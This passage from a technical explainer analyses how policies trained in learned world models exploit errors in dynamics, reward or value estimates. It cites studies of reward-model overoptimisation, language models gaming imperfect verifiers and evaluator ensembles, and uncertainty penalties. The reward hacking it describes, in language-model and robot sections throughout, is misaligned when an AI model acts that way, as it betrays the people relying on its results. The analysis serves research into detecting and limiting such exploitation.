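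The effect is weaker when the data are more varied, as the lower scores on Hopper's medium-replay data show. With varied data, there are many ways to stay within the data, and the policy needs the reward to choose among them. A world model also needs varied data to predict the results of new actions, so collecting such data improves the model but makes the policy depend more on the reward head being right.

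### Planners and trained policies

All these policies learned from a reward and then acted without using it. A planner, by contrast, uses the reward at every decision. For example, the Flappy Bird agent scored imagined sequences of actions with its frozen heads, and Hibbard's agent always takes the action with the highest expected future utility.

The difference between a planner and a trained policy matters when somebody corrects the reward head. In the frozen model, dropping the mug earned 0.86 and lowering it earned 0.84. If the owners set the reward for a dropped mug to 0, a planner compares 0 with 0.84 and lowers the next mug. A trained policy keeps dropping mugs, because the old rewards shaped its weights and it doesn't use the head to choose actions. In Dreamer 4, the reward head scores imagined rollouts and the policy head chooses the actions, so correcting the reward head would have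 no effect until the engineers repeated the training on imagined rollouts.

McKinney and colleagues argue more generally that if a learned reward works only for the agent trained alongside it, and its users then discard the reward and keep the agent, they have in effect learned a policy and used the reward only as a training aid.

A planner keeps using the reward head, but the head's errors also affect its actions immediately. It searches for the highest score at every decision, so a false reward anywhere within reach can change what it does. Many planners also look only a few steps ahead and use a value function to estimate later rewards, and that function reflects the reward it was trained on. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 15-step plan, the value at the end still has a weight of 0.86, so a planner with a corrected head and an old value function would keep most of its old preferences. If it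 also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each imagined step, it will be as unlikely as the trained policy to try the handle.

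## Which errors policies exploit: dynamics, reward or value estimates

Suppose a policy trained in the workshop's frozen model scores well there but breaks real mugs. The world model may have predicted that a dropped mug lands upright. The reward head may have scored a mug lying on its side as a success. Or the value function may have overestimated the value of the moment the gripper opens, because every imagined rollout stopped there. Recordings of drops would help correct the world model, and labelled pictures of fallen mugs would help correct the reward head. Fixing the value function would require longer rollouts or more pessimistic value estimates.

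A policy's failure doesn't show whether it exploited errors in the dynamics, the reward or the value estimates, because exploiting any of them raises the score that training maximises. Theory can show how much damage each kind of error could do, but the best evidence about which kind policies exploit comes from experiments in which at least one of the three components was exact or absent.

### A bound that separates reward error from dynamics error

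Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend a 2018 bound that assumed a known reward. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ be the largest error that the reward model makes for any state and action, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. For deterministic dynamics, a policy's return in the model differs from its real return by at most

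$$m_{\text{rew}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + m_{\text{dyn}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

where the two multipliers are

$$m_{\text{rew}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad m_{\text{dyn}} = m_{\text{rew}} \times \frac{\gamma\,(1+L_\pi)\,L_r}{1-\gamma\,(1+L_\pi)\,L_f}$$

The Lipschitz constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change as their inputs change. The bound holds only if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1.

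Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = 0.5$ and $L_r = L_\pi = 1$. A reward error can recur at every step, so the bound multiplies it by $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. A dynamics error does more, because it moves the imagined state away from the real one and the policy then acts on the wrong state. With these constants $L_f(1+L_\pi) = 1$, so an existing gap carries over in full to the next step, and each step can add another $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. After $t$ steps the gap can reach $t\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$, which can change the reward by $2t\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. The discounted total is

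$$2\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} t\,\gamma^t = \frac{2 \times 0.9}{(0.1)^2}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} = 180\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

Reward error is measured in units of reward and dynamics error as a distance between states, so their relative harm depends on the size of each, and dynamics errors aren't necessarily 18 times as harmful. The multiplier is also very sensitive to the constants. Lowering $L_f$ to 0.3 reduces it from 180 to 39, and raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases it to 19,800.

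The theorem does not cover the workshop. A difference of a millimetre can determine whether a mug tips over, and the reward then jumps from 0 to 1, so neither the dynamics nor the reward has a moderate Lipschitz constant. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is 1 or more.

The bound held for all 525 tested combinations of environment, policy and imperfect model. In a few cases the real gap came within 0.1% of the bound, but at the median the bound was about 65 times too large. It was looser on the 150 synthetic environments (286 times) than on the 375 versions of a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost (29 times).

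Timor and colleagues also used the bound to calculate how to divide a data budget between recorded transitions and reward labels. With the worst-case constants, their formula overstated the best ratio of transitions to labels by a median factor of nearly 2,000 on the control problem. When they replaced those constants with the measured effect of each error on the policy's value, the typical prediction on their nonlinear test functions was accurate to within about 6%. The worst-case constants therefore greatly exaggerate the importance of dynamics errors, at least in these simple environments.

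The reward may still be easier to learn. In a synthetic environment that Timor and colleagues built from small random networks for the true dynamics and reward, ten times as much data cut the squared reward error by about 89% but the squared dynamics error by only 22%. They suggest that this is because the reward is a single number, while a state consists of many. But they measured both errors on held-out data of the same kind as the training data, and a trained policy may reach states unlike those in that data.

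### Random noise and systematic bias

Reward errors also differ in kind. Timor and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow them. If each observed reward contains fresh random noise that averages zero, the estimated gradient is correct on average. The noise only adds variance, and averaging over $K$ rollouts divides this added variance by $K$.

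A systematic error behaves differently. Suppose the reward model adds a bias $b(s,a)$ that depends on the state and action, and let $B$ be the total discounted bias that the policy collects on average. The mean squared error of the estimated gradient $\tilde{g}$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{g} - g\|^2 = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{Var}[\tilde{g}^{(1)}] + \|\nabla B\|^2$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $\tilde{g}^{(1)}$ is the estimate from one rollout. More rollouts shrink only the first term. The second depends on how the collected bias changes with the policy. A bonus for fallen mugs, for example, pushes the policy towards fallen mugs.

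If a person scores each attempt with a random error of 0.5, the average over 100 attempts is off by only about 0.05. This reassuring result about noise applies to fresh human labels but not to a frozen reward head, which makes the same error every time it receives the same latent. The head's errors may look random across a test set, but each one is a fixed bias, and longer training makes the policy better at finding those that raise its predicted reward.

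### Why a worst-case bound doesn't predict what a policy will exploit

The bound uses the largest error anywhere and holds for any sufficiently smooth policy, including one that never goes near that error. It also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although training steers the policy only toward overestimates.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a definition closer to what happens in training. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true dynamics rank them the other way round. The size of an error therefore matters less than whether it reverses a ranking. The workshop's model would still pick the right policy if it underrated every policy by 0.3, but it would pick the wrong one if it overrated dropping the mug just enough to put it 0.02 ahead of lowering it.

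The paper proves that exploitation in this sense is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It derives a corresponding result for reward hacking, where an error in the reward makes the ranking wrong. For a finite set of policies, some conditions guarantee that a reward cannot be hacked, but no matching conditions rule out exploitation of the dynamics. Under a looser definition of exploitation, the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which an agent can avoid it.

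A proof that a reversed pair exists doesn't show that training will find it or that the difference will matter. Experiments are more informative about both.

### Learned dynamics without a learned reward

In Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber used evolutionary search to find a controller that maximized the total number of steps survived. One controller survived almost to the limit in the model but did worse than random play in the game. Edge-of-reach values cannot explain this failure, because the method used no value function.

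The only learned part of the score was the prediction of death, and it doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In the imagined game, monsters failed to fire, or fireballs faded as the player moved. The model was wrong to predict a room without fireballs, but reasonable to predict survival in one. Dynamics and reward errors can't be fully separated here, because one recurrent network predicted both the next latent and death, but the visible failures were in the dynamics. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that this weakness may be why many earlier researchers learned a dynamics model without letting it fully replace the environment.

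MOReL's unpenalised runs are a second case. Kidambi and colleagues calculated the reward from a known formula, so it could be wrong only when the model predicted a wrong state.

Value errors are an unlikely explanation there too. The policy was trained by natural policy gradient, which estimates each update from whole batches of rollouts, and these could last 400 or 500 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards after step 400 would be discounted to less than 2% of their value. Kidambi and colleagues list no value network among their settings for policy training. Many implementations of this method use one as a baseline to reduce noise in the updates, but a network used only as a baseline doesn't change their average direction. The decline in real returns after a few hundred updates therefore points to the dynamics.

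The size of the overestimate fits this reading. On Hopper, the policy trained without a detector scored about 30% more in the model than in the real environment. A learned model that predicts plausible states can inflate a return by predicting that the body runs slightly better than it would, but it can't easily produce an absurdly high return.

### Exact dynamics and reward with a learned value function

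Errors in the value function typically produce absurdly high return estimates. When Sims and colleagues gave MOBILE's training procedure the true dynamics and rewards, the value function was the only remaining source of error, and most of the policies failed. With learned models and no penalty, the estimated values exceeded ten billion while the predicted rewards stayed normal.

Rollout length largely explains why this result seems to contradict MOReL's, even though both studies used Hopper and Walker2d. Longer rollouts give less weight to the final value estimate and more to the world model's predictions.

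In the worked bound, a longer rollout gives the final value estimate less weight but lets dynamics errors distort the rewards more. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value estimate has a weight of 59% after 5 steps and 0.5% after 50, while the possible distortion rises from up to $14.7\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ to up to $174\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. These figures are worst cases and leave out the effect of a wrong final state on its own value, but the direction of the change holds generally.

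### Fixed reward models for text

Reward error can be tested separately from dynamics error in language models, because their dynamics are exact and do not have to be learned. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the next state is the text with that piece added.

The standard study of this case is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Measuring over-optimisation with people would have required a great many human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then held a proxy fixed, optimised a language model against it, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

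They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far the result had moved from the original model by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

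with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and then fall, although the proxy's own score keeps improving.

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold reward peaks at a gain of 0.625 when $d = 1.25$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 12 answers. By $d = 2.5$, or the best of about 1,400 answers, the gain has disappeared, because choosing from more answers makes it more likely that the chosen one is an answer the proxy overrates.

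Best-of-$n$ uses no value function or gradient, so the decline must come from the reward model. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons reduced the decline. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score achievable at a given KL distance from the initial policy. Dreamer 4 uses a similar penalty, which may therefore limit how far a policy exploits the reward head without making the head more reliable. The gold scores also came from a model, so the curves measure disagreement with that model rather than with people.

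Timor and colleagues classify this over-optimisation as a systematic failure, unlike zero-mean noise. They also cite *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is about programs that check a language model's answers and make false positives and false negatives at different rates. If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, a right answer still receives a higher average reward (0.8) than a wrong one (0.1). But if one style of wrong answer passes 90% of the time, it receives 0.9 on average, more than a right answer, and training will favour it.

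The same problem can occur in robotics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on rewards from a general vision-language model, which judged from images whether a nut-assembly task was complete. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. In one sequence, the model misjudged the images and reported success before the nut was in place, while the environment's reward was still zero.

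### Learned success predictors in video world models

A video world model adds a second source of false successes. The judge may label a failure as a success, as in nut assembly, or the world model may show the robot succeeding when the same actions would fail in reality. In the second case, even a perfect judge of images would give the reward.

*WMPO* (2025) judges success with a small video classifier trained on real attempts. The last clip of each successful attempt is a positive example, while earlier clips from that attempt and clips from any part of a failed one are negatives. The classifier then scores clips along the video of an imagined attempt, which counts as a success if any clip passes a threshold.

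That rule gives the policy many chances, because the classifier only has to wrongly pass one clip. If each clip from a failed attempt had a 1% chance of passing, independently of the others, a video with 50 clips would pass about 40% of the time. The real rate would be lower because neighbouring clips overlap.

Jiang and colleagues tested WMPO for their WoVR paper. It raised average success across four groups of LIBERO tasks from 40.5% to 50.9%, but success on the longest tasks stayed at 13.8%. They attribute the lack of improvement on those tasks to a less reliable world model. Their comparison doesn't rule out the classifier as another cause, since it has more chances to make a mistake in a longer video.

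The paper has other evidence of errors in the dynamics model. In one example, a rollout imagined from the start of a task ended in success although the real attempt failed. When the rollout began close to the critical moment, the video model correctly predicted the failure. A small image classifier also worked about as well as a large vision-language model as the source of reward, which suggests that the choice of reward model was not the main limit in this system.

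*WorldGuide* (2026) describes one source of such false videos. A world model trained only on expert demonstrations has no examples of failure, so its predictions are biased towards success even when the robot's actions are poor. *WorldGuide* pretrains the model on recordings with many failures, then trains it on matched pairs of successes and failures before freezing it. Training the reward head on more labels would not fix this bias, because the failure is already missing from the latents the head receives.

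Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment, swapping one part at a time, in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*. They trained a video model on 90 LIBERO tasks, then used it to improve policies on four sets of tasks absent from its training data. The policies started from one demonstration per task and trained with GRPO, which compares attempts within a group and needs no value function. Any exploitation therefore had to involve the dynamics or the reward.

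The experiments tested three ways of judging success: a classifier trained on just ten demonstrations per group of tasks; Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model used without further training; and Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data that included the target tasks. The table gives actual success rates in the LIBERO simulator.

| World model | Judge of success | Object tasks (%) | Goal tasks (%) | All four groups (%) |
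|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imagined training | – | 46.4 | 52.2 | 43.4 |
| No data from the target tasks | Ten-demonstration classifier | 23.2 | 37.2 | 31.7 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 46.0 | 56.8 | 49.4 |
| | Robometer | 50.0 | 61.8 | 50.6 |
| Ten target demonstrations added | Ten-demonstration classifier | 45.8 | 44.0 | 40.0 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 56.4 | 58.2 | 54.5 |
| | Robometer | 64.8 | 53.2 | 53.2 |

With the weak classifier, training in imagination left the policy worse than before. Replacing only the classifier with Qwen3-VL added 17.7 points in the first world model, so the reward was clearly at fault. Wang and colleagues explain that the classifier had learned what expert demonstrations look like and misjudged the video model's imperfect images. The same classifier did less harm in the second world model, which shows that reward errors interact with errors in the world model.

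Once the judge was reasonably good, the world model mattered more. Robometer had been trained on the target tasks, yet it beat Qwen3-VL by only 1.2 points in the first world model and did worse in the second. In a separate comparison, Wang and colleagues kept Qwen3-VL as the judge, with an added check that discarded doubtful successes. Average success rose from 52.3% to 66.0% when they fine-tuned the world model on 500 attempts at each group of tasks.

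The balance between dynamics and reward errors also varied by task. On the Object tasks, which involve unfamiliar objects, success did not exceed 50.0% with any judge in the first world model but reached 79.8% with the fine-tuned one, which points to errors in the dynamics. On the Goal tasks, fine-tuning raised success only from 60.2% to 63.4%, and Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to Qwen3-VL's poorer judgements on those tasks. The evidence for this is mixed, since Robometer did better than Qwen3-VL in one world model and worse in the other.

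A frozen world model and a frozen judge can still work well together. Training a policy inside a world model raised a physical arm's average success rate on four tasks from 50.0% to 71.7%, with 30 attempts per task. The world model had been fine-tuned on about four hours of unstructured play, and Qwen3-VL was the judge.

Other methods try to reduce the influence of false successes. *HaWMPO* (2026) adjusts the reward with a separate model trained to recognise hallucinated video. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) uses imagined outcomes only to rank fixed candidate actions and choose which real attempts the policy should copy. A wrong ranking can select a poor example, but the policy never trains directly on imagined success.

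### Which error dominates in which setting

| Setting | Dynamics | Reward | Value function | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom agent | Learned | Steps survived, with death predicted | None | Dynamics |
| MOReL without its detector | Learned | Known | Little or no role | Dynamics |
| D4RL with rollouts of a few steps | Learned or exact | Learned or exact | Learned | Value |
| Text with a fixed reward model | Exact | Learned | None in best-of-$n$ | Reward |
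| Atari with a frozen reward model | Exact | Learned | Learned | Reward |
| Robot video models with GRPO | Learned | Learned | None | Dynamics or reward, depending on the task |

Value errors dominate when short rollouts depend on an unconstrained value function and the model is accurate over those few steps. Dynamics errors dominate when rollouts are long and the reward is known or easy to judge. Reward errors dominate when the dynamics are exact, or when the judge was trained on too few failures and too few of the world model's images. The Atari row is slightly less certain than the text row because the Atari agents also learned values, but the predicted reward itself rose while the real score collapsed.

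Dreamer 4 learns a world model, a reward head and a value function, and its published experiments don't show which one's errors limit it. The workshop's owners don't know this about their own system either, but they could find out with a modest number of real attempts. They would take action sequences that succeed in the model and repeat them on the arm from the same starting positions. If the mug breaks and the reward head scores the real images as a failure, the world model was wrong. If the head scores the broken mug as a success, the head is wrong. If short imagined rollouts match reality in both states and rewards, but the value function predicted much more reward than the rest of the attempt produces, the value function is wrong.

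## Whether uncertainty estimates find the errors that matter

Repeating imagined successes on the real arm reveals the model's errors only after the policy has learned to exploit them. An uncertainty penalty should keep the policy away from those errors during training, without any trials on the real arm. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is high wherever the model is wrong in the policy's favour.

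### Randomness and ignorance

Suppose the arm's logs contained 1,000 drops from ten centimetres, and the mug stayed upright in 450 of them. A good model would predict a 45% chance of success, and recording more drops would not make the next one easier to predict. Researchers call this randomness in the environment aleatoric uncertainty. The actual logs contain no such drops, so the model has no basis for estimating the chance. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, and a few dozen recorded drops would remove most of it. The penalty should reflect epistemic uncertainty, because the average return already accounts for a known 45% chance.

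A network that outputs a bell curve learns its variance from the scatter of logged outcomes around its predictions. The predicted variance therefore mostly reflects randomness, plus any pattern the network failed to fit. The logs don't determine this variance for actions that nobody took. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) notes that the variance of a learned decoder doesn't separate randomness from missing data. Ensemble disagreement is a better measure of uncertainty from missing data, because networks with different starting weights tend to agree where data constrain them and can differ elsewhere.

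Some methods add the two together. For $N$ networks with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the ensemble variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

If two networks predict rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, predicted variance contributes 0.01 and disagreement 0.09.

In a deterministic simulator, all of the model's error comes from its imperfect fit to the dynamics rather than from randomness. Benechehab and colleagues divide this error into estimation error, caused by too little data, and approximation error, which arises when no network of the chosen kind can represent the true dynamics. Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble can reveal estimation error, but it may miss approximation error entirely because every network has the same limitation.

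### When every network makes the same mistake

Suppose three networks all predict a reward of 1.6 for an unfamiliar action whose true reward is 0.2. Their disagreement is zero, so the penalised reward is $1.6 - \lambda \times 0 = 1.6$ for any penalty weight $\lambda$. The policy would choose this action over a familiar one whose true reward is 1.0. If one network had predicted 0.4 instead, the average would be 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.57. A weight of 1 would then reduce the penalised reward to 0.63, and the policy would choose the familiar action.

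An error that all the networks share shifts the average but cancels out when they are compared with each other. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this point about groups of models that judge text. Disagreement reflects the errors specific to each judge and misses the common part, which a search for high scores can exploit. If each of $N$ networks has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, then

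$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

where the disagreement is the sample variance. With $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and five networks, the average is typically wrong by 0.92, but the networks typically differ by only 0.45. Using 100 networks reduces the error only to 0.90.

The networks' errors are likely to be highly correlated because the networks usually have the same architecture and train on the same logs. The arm's logs show mugs staying upright after gentle releases, so all its networks learn that released mugs stay upright, and similar networks tend to extrapolate this in similar ways.

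*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows one such tendency in a toy system whose next state jumps as the action changes. Ordinary networks predicted values between the two sides of the jump, though the data contained none. A mug that either stands or topples creates a similar jump, and every member of an ensemble may predict a state in between.

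Uncertainty estimates don't reveal rewards that are consistently mislabelled. If the person labelling the logs marked every fallen mug as a success, every network would learn to predict a reward of 1 for fallen mugs. Their predictions would agree, the predicted variance would be small, and the state would be close to plenty of logged data. More data with the same labels would only lower the estimated uncertainty. Random labelling mistakes do raise the predicted variance, which should be about 0.09 if one fallen mug in ten has the wrong label.

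### Tests against the true error

The most thorough test of these estimates comes from Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared six estimates with the squared error in the predicted next state, using two kinds of data:

- For the transfer test, they trained networks on one D4RL dataset and tested them on data that other policies had collected with the same simulated body.
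- For the exploitation test, they trained policies in the model without a penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed each imagined state and action in the simulator to find the true next state.

The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the estimate puts the errors in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one.

| Estimate | Transfer, HalfCheetah | Transfer, Hopper | Exploitation, HalfCheetah | Exploitation, Hopper |
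|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

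The top four estimates are clearly informative, but on HalfCheetah they were much less accurate for exploitative policies, which are the ones a penalty has to stop. Their Pearson correlations with the error for those policies were at most 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about a quarter of the error's variation.

Lu and colleagues also found that errors come in spikes, after which a rollout can return to realistic states. They tested how well each uncertainty estimate picks out the worst 1% of predictions. The ensemble variance was higher for a bad prediction than for an ordinary one 93% of the time, but its average precision was only 0.27, so at a typical threshold most of the predictions it flagged would be false alarms. The estimates were worse at detecting distance from the logged data, and could be low even far from it. Lu and colleagues think this may help explain why model-based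 methods succeed, since a policy can use unfamiliar actions that the model predicts correctly.

These results support using uncertainty estimates for dynamics. The networks also predicted reward, but none of the results measures errors in those predictions, so they don't show whether uncertainty estimates are useful for reward heads.

Better correlations don't by themselves produce better policies. For each D4RL dataset, Lu and colleagues searched over the estimate, its weight, the rollout length and the number of networks. This raised the average score from 34.2, for MOPO in their own code, to 65.2. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with MOPO's original estimate, a weight of 39 and rollouts of 43 steps, so the improvement there can't have come from a different kind of estimate. Sims and colleagues' work suggests that longer rollouts may have helped by reducing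 overestimated values.

Benechehab and colleagues tested calibration, meaning how well the predicted spread matches the actual errors. On Hopper's medium data, the mismatch (0 is perfect, 1 the worst possible) was 0.06 for their single autoregressive model and 0.23 for an ensemble, whose predicted spread was larger than its actual errors. Policies trained with these models scored 67.0 and 14.1, respectively. On the random data, the two scores were about equal, at 31.3 and 32.0.

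In most of the datasets, measures of calibration were among the best predictors of the policy's score. However, the study covered only one simulated body and three kinds of model, with three runs each, and kept the best policy from each run by real return. The autoregressive model also did worse over longer rollouts. After ten steps on the random data, it explained 50% of the variation in the state, while the ensemble explained 94%. An estimate that is well calibrated for one step can therefore be a poor guide to a long rollout.

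Distance from the logged data is an alternative to disagreement between networks. Tennenholtz and Mannor penalise a state and action according to their average distance from the nearest logged examples. They measure distance by how much the model's predicted next state, and its predicted variance, change along the path between two latents. This method would penalise an action far from the data even if all three networks agreed on 1.6. But the measure depends on the learned model. If the model wrongly predicts nearly the same outcome for a gentle release and a long drop, with the same variance, the measure may treat the two as close together. Tennenholtz and Mannor report better results than earlier model-based methods on simulated control and driving tasks.

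### Ensembles of reward models

MOPO's penalty covers the predicted reward, but it combines the reward's standard deviation with those of the state. If the state's standard deviations combine to 2.0, a fivefold increase in the reward's standard deviation, from 0.1 to 0.5, raises the penalty by only 3%, from $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 0.1^2} = 2.00$ to $\sqrt{2.0^2 + 0.5^2} = 2.06$. Separate penalties for the state and the reward, each with its own weight, would avoid this.

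Most of the evidence on reward ensembles comes from language models, because their dynamics are exact. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used ensembles of reward models both to train language models and to choose among their answers. They found that a language model optimised against one reward model may not score better on another trained on the same data. So the training data do not fully determine the reward, and an ensemble can detect some of this uncertainty.

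Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models outperformed single reward models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as expected if shared training produces shared errors. But no ensemble prevented several kinds of reward hacking, because all the members made similar mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit in a system that trains a language model on other models' judgements of its answers, without access to the correct answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first but fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single evaluator. The policy had apparently found answers that all of the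 evaluators scored highly.

These results differ from those in McKinney and colleagues' grid world, where averaging five reward networks prevented every failure. A likely reason is that the false rewards there came from each network's random starting weights, so they were largely independent across networks.

Measuring how often pairs of judges fail together isn't enough to rule out shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2026 result by Chen that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail at once. For example, if three judges are each wrong half the time and no two judges' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never.

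### The robotic world model

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) tested a disagreement penalty on physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. The policies had to make the robots walk at a commanded velocity.

The world model RWM-U (called RWM-O in an earlier version of the paper) reads the last 32 steps with a recurrent network. Five heads then predict the next observation, which includes the body's velocity and the joint positions. The model's prediction is the average of the five heads' mean predictions, and its uncertainty estimate is the variance among those means. During training, the model predicts eight steps ahead from its own outputs, so it learns to handle the small errors in them.

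Li and colleagues train the policy in the frozen model with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, on 100-step rollouts, each covering two seconds of walking. They call the combination MOPO-PPO. The reward is a formula applied to the model's predictions, so there is no learned reward head.

In a test on ANYmal D, the uncertainty estimate and the prediction error both rose as the rollout went on. This is weaker evidence than Lu and colleagues' correlations, because both tend to grow with rollout length. The five heads also share one recurrent network, so a mistake in its features can affect all of them.

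The policies depended heavily on the penalty weight. At 0.5 or less, they earned high rewards in the model but failed badly under the real dynamics, with collisions or no walking. At 2.0 or more, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. A weight of 1.0 produced stable walking. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern on the physical robots at weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0, but give no scores.

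Training with no penalty was tested only in simulation, where walking policies fell and collided, while robot-arm policies for reaching a target were less affected when the data covered the task well. The physical trials therefore show that a weak penalty is dangerous, but they don't measure how much a penalty helps compared with having none.

Li and colleagues do give scores for ANYmal D with different mixtures of training data, each with a million steps in total:

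| Training data or policy | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Simulated data only | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 20% real data | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 40% real data | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 60% real data | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Policy trained online in a simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

With 20% real data, about an hour of walking, the offline policy slightly outperformed one that had trained online in a carefully tuned simulator. More real data made the policy worse and caused more failures. Li and colleagues explain that the real recordings contained few risky movements, so the model learned less about what leads to a fall. The penalty didn't make up for the missing examples.

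The real recordings also lacked labels for contact between the robot's body and the ground. The reward formula uses contact information to penalise unwanted contact and to reward ANYmal D for lifting its feet. Li and colleagues found that training without the labels made the reward noisy and the policy unstable, so they took the labels from simulated data. The uncertainty estimate covers only the predicted observations, so a wrong contact prediction can distort the reward without increasing the uncertainty penalty.

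### Energy-based transition models

The energy-based method, MC-ETM, adds a check on whether a predicted transition looks realistic. A network assigns an energy $E(s,a,s')$ to each state, action and next state, with lower energy for likelier transitions. To make a prediction, the method starts from a rough guess and adjusts it towards lower energy.

Training shows the network each real next state $s'_0$ alongside 20 false ones, and minimises

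$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{-E(s,a,s'_0)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{20} e^{-E(s,a,s'_i)}}$$

The program makes the false states hard to detect by compressing the real next state into a latent, altering the latent slightly and decoding the result. The network therefore has to learn small differences, such as whether a mug is standing on the shelf or sunk a centimetre into it.

MC-ETM ends a rollout when even the lowest-energy next state it can find has a high energy. This could catch an error that all the networks share, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. Adding 5 to the energy of every candidate for one state and action multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the loss by $e^{-5}$, which leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore trains the networks to identify the most plausible next state, but not to assign high energy to every next state when an action is unfamiliar. The method relies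 on the networks learning to do that anyway.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty estimates do find the errors that matter. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the correlation between energy and prediction error was 0.79. However, the unfamiliar examples in that test were ordinary examples with added noise, and a policy searching for high rewards may find errors that look less unusual.

Within the region it trusts, MC-ETM penalises disagreement about the value of the next state, as MOBILE does. The ablation on D4RL's medium data separates the two safeguards:

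| Version | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.0 | 92.7 | 76.9 |
| Rollouts never stopped for high energy | 93.5 | 89.5 | 73.6 |
| No penalty for disagreement | 69.3 | 66.0 | 54.9 |

The disagreement penalty contributed much more than the energy check. This doesn't prove that the penalty caught errors in the dynamics, because rollouts lasted only five steps, and without a penalty, rollouts that short can fail just because values are overestimated. Across all twelve datasets, MC-ETM averaged 80.8, barely above MOBILE's 80.0.

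A separate network computes the reward, and the penalty includes no term for that network's errors. If the reward network scores a fallen mug as a success, and the energy-based models all predict that the mug will fall, the policy receives the full false reward.

### Choosing the penalty weight

MC-ETM's published results use penalty weights from 0.5 to 2.5 and a range of energy thresholds, tuned to the dataset. Its ablations suggest the 95th percentile of energies in the training data as a default threshold, which can be set without real trials. The penalty weight is harder to set because it has to convert uncertainty into units of reward.

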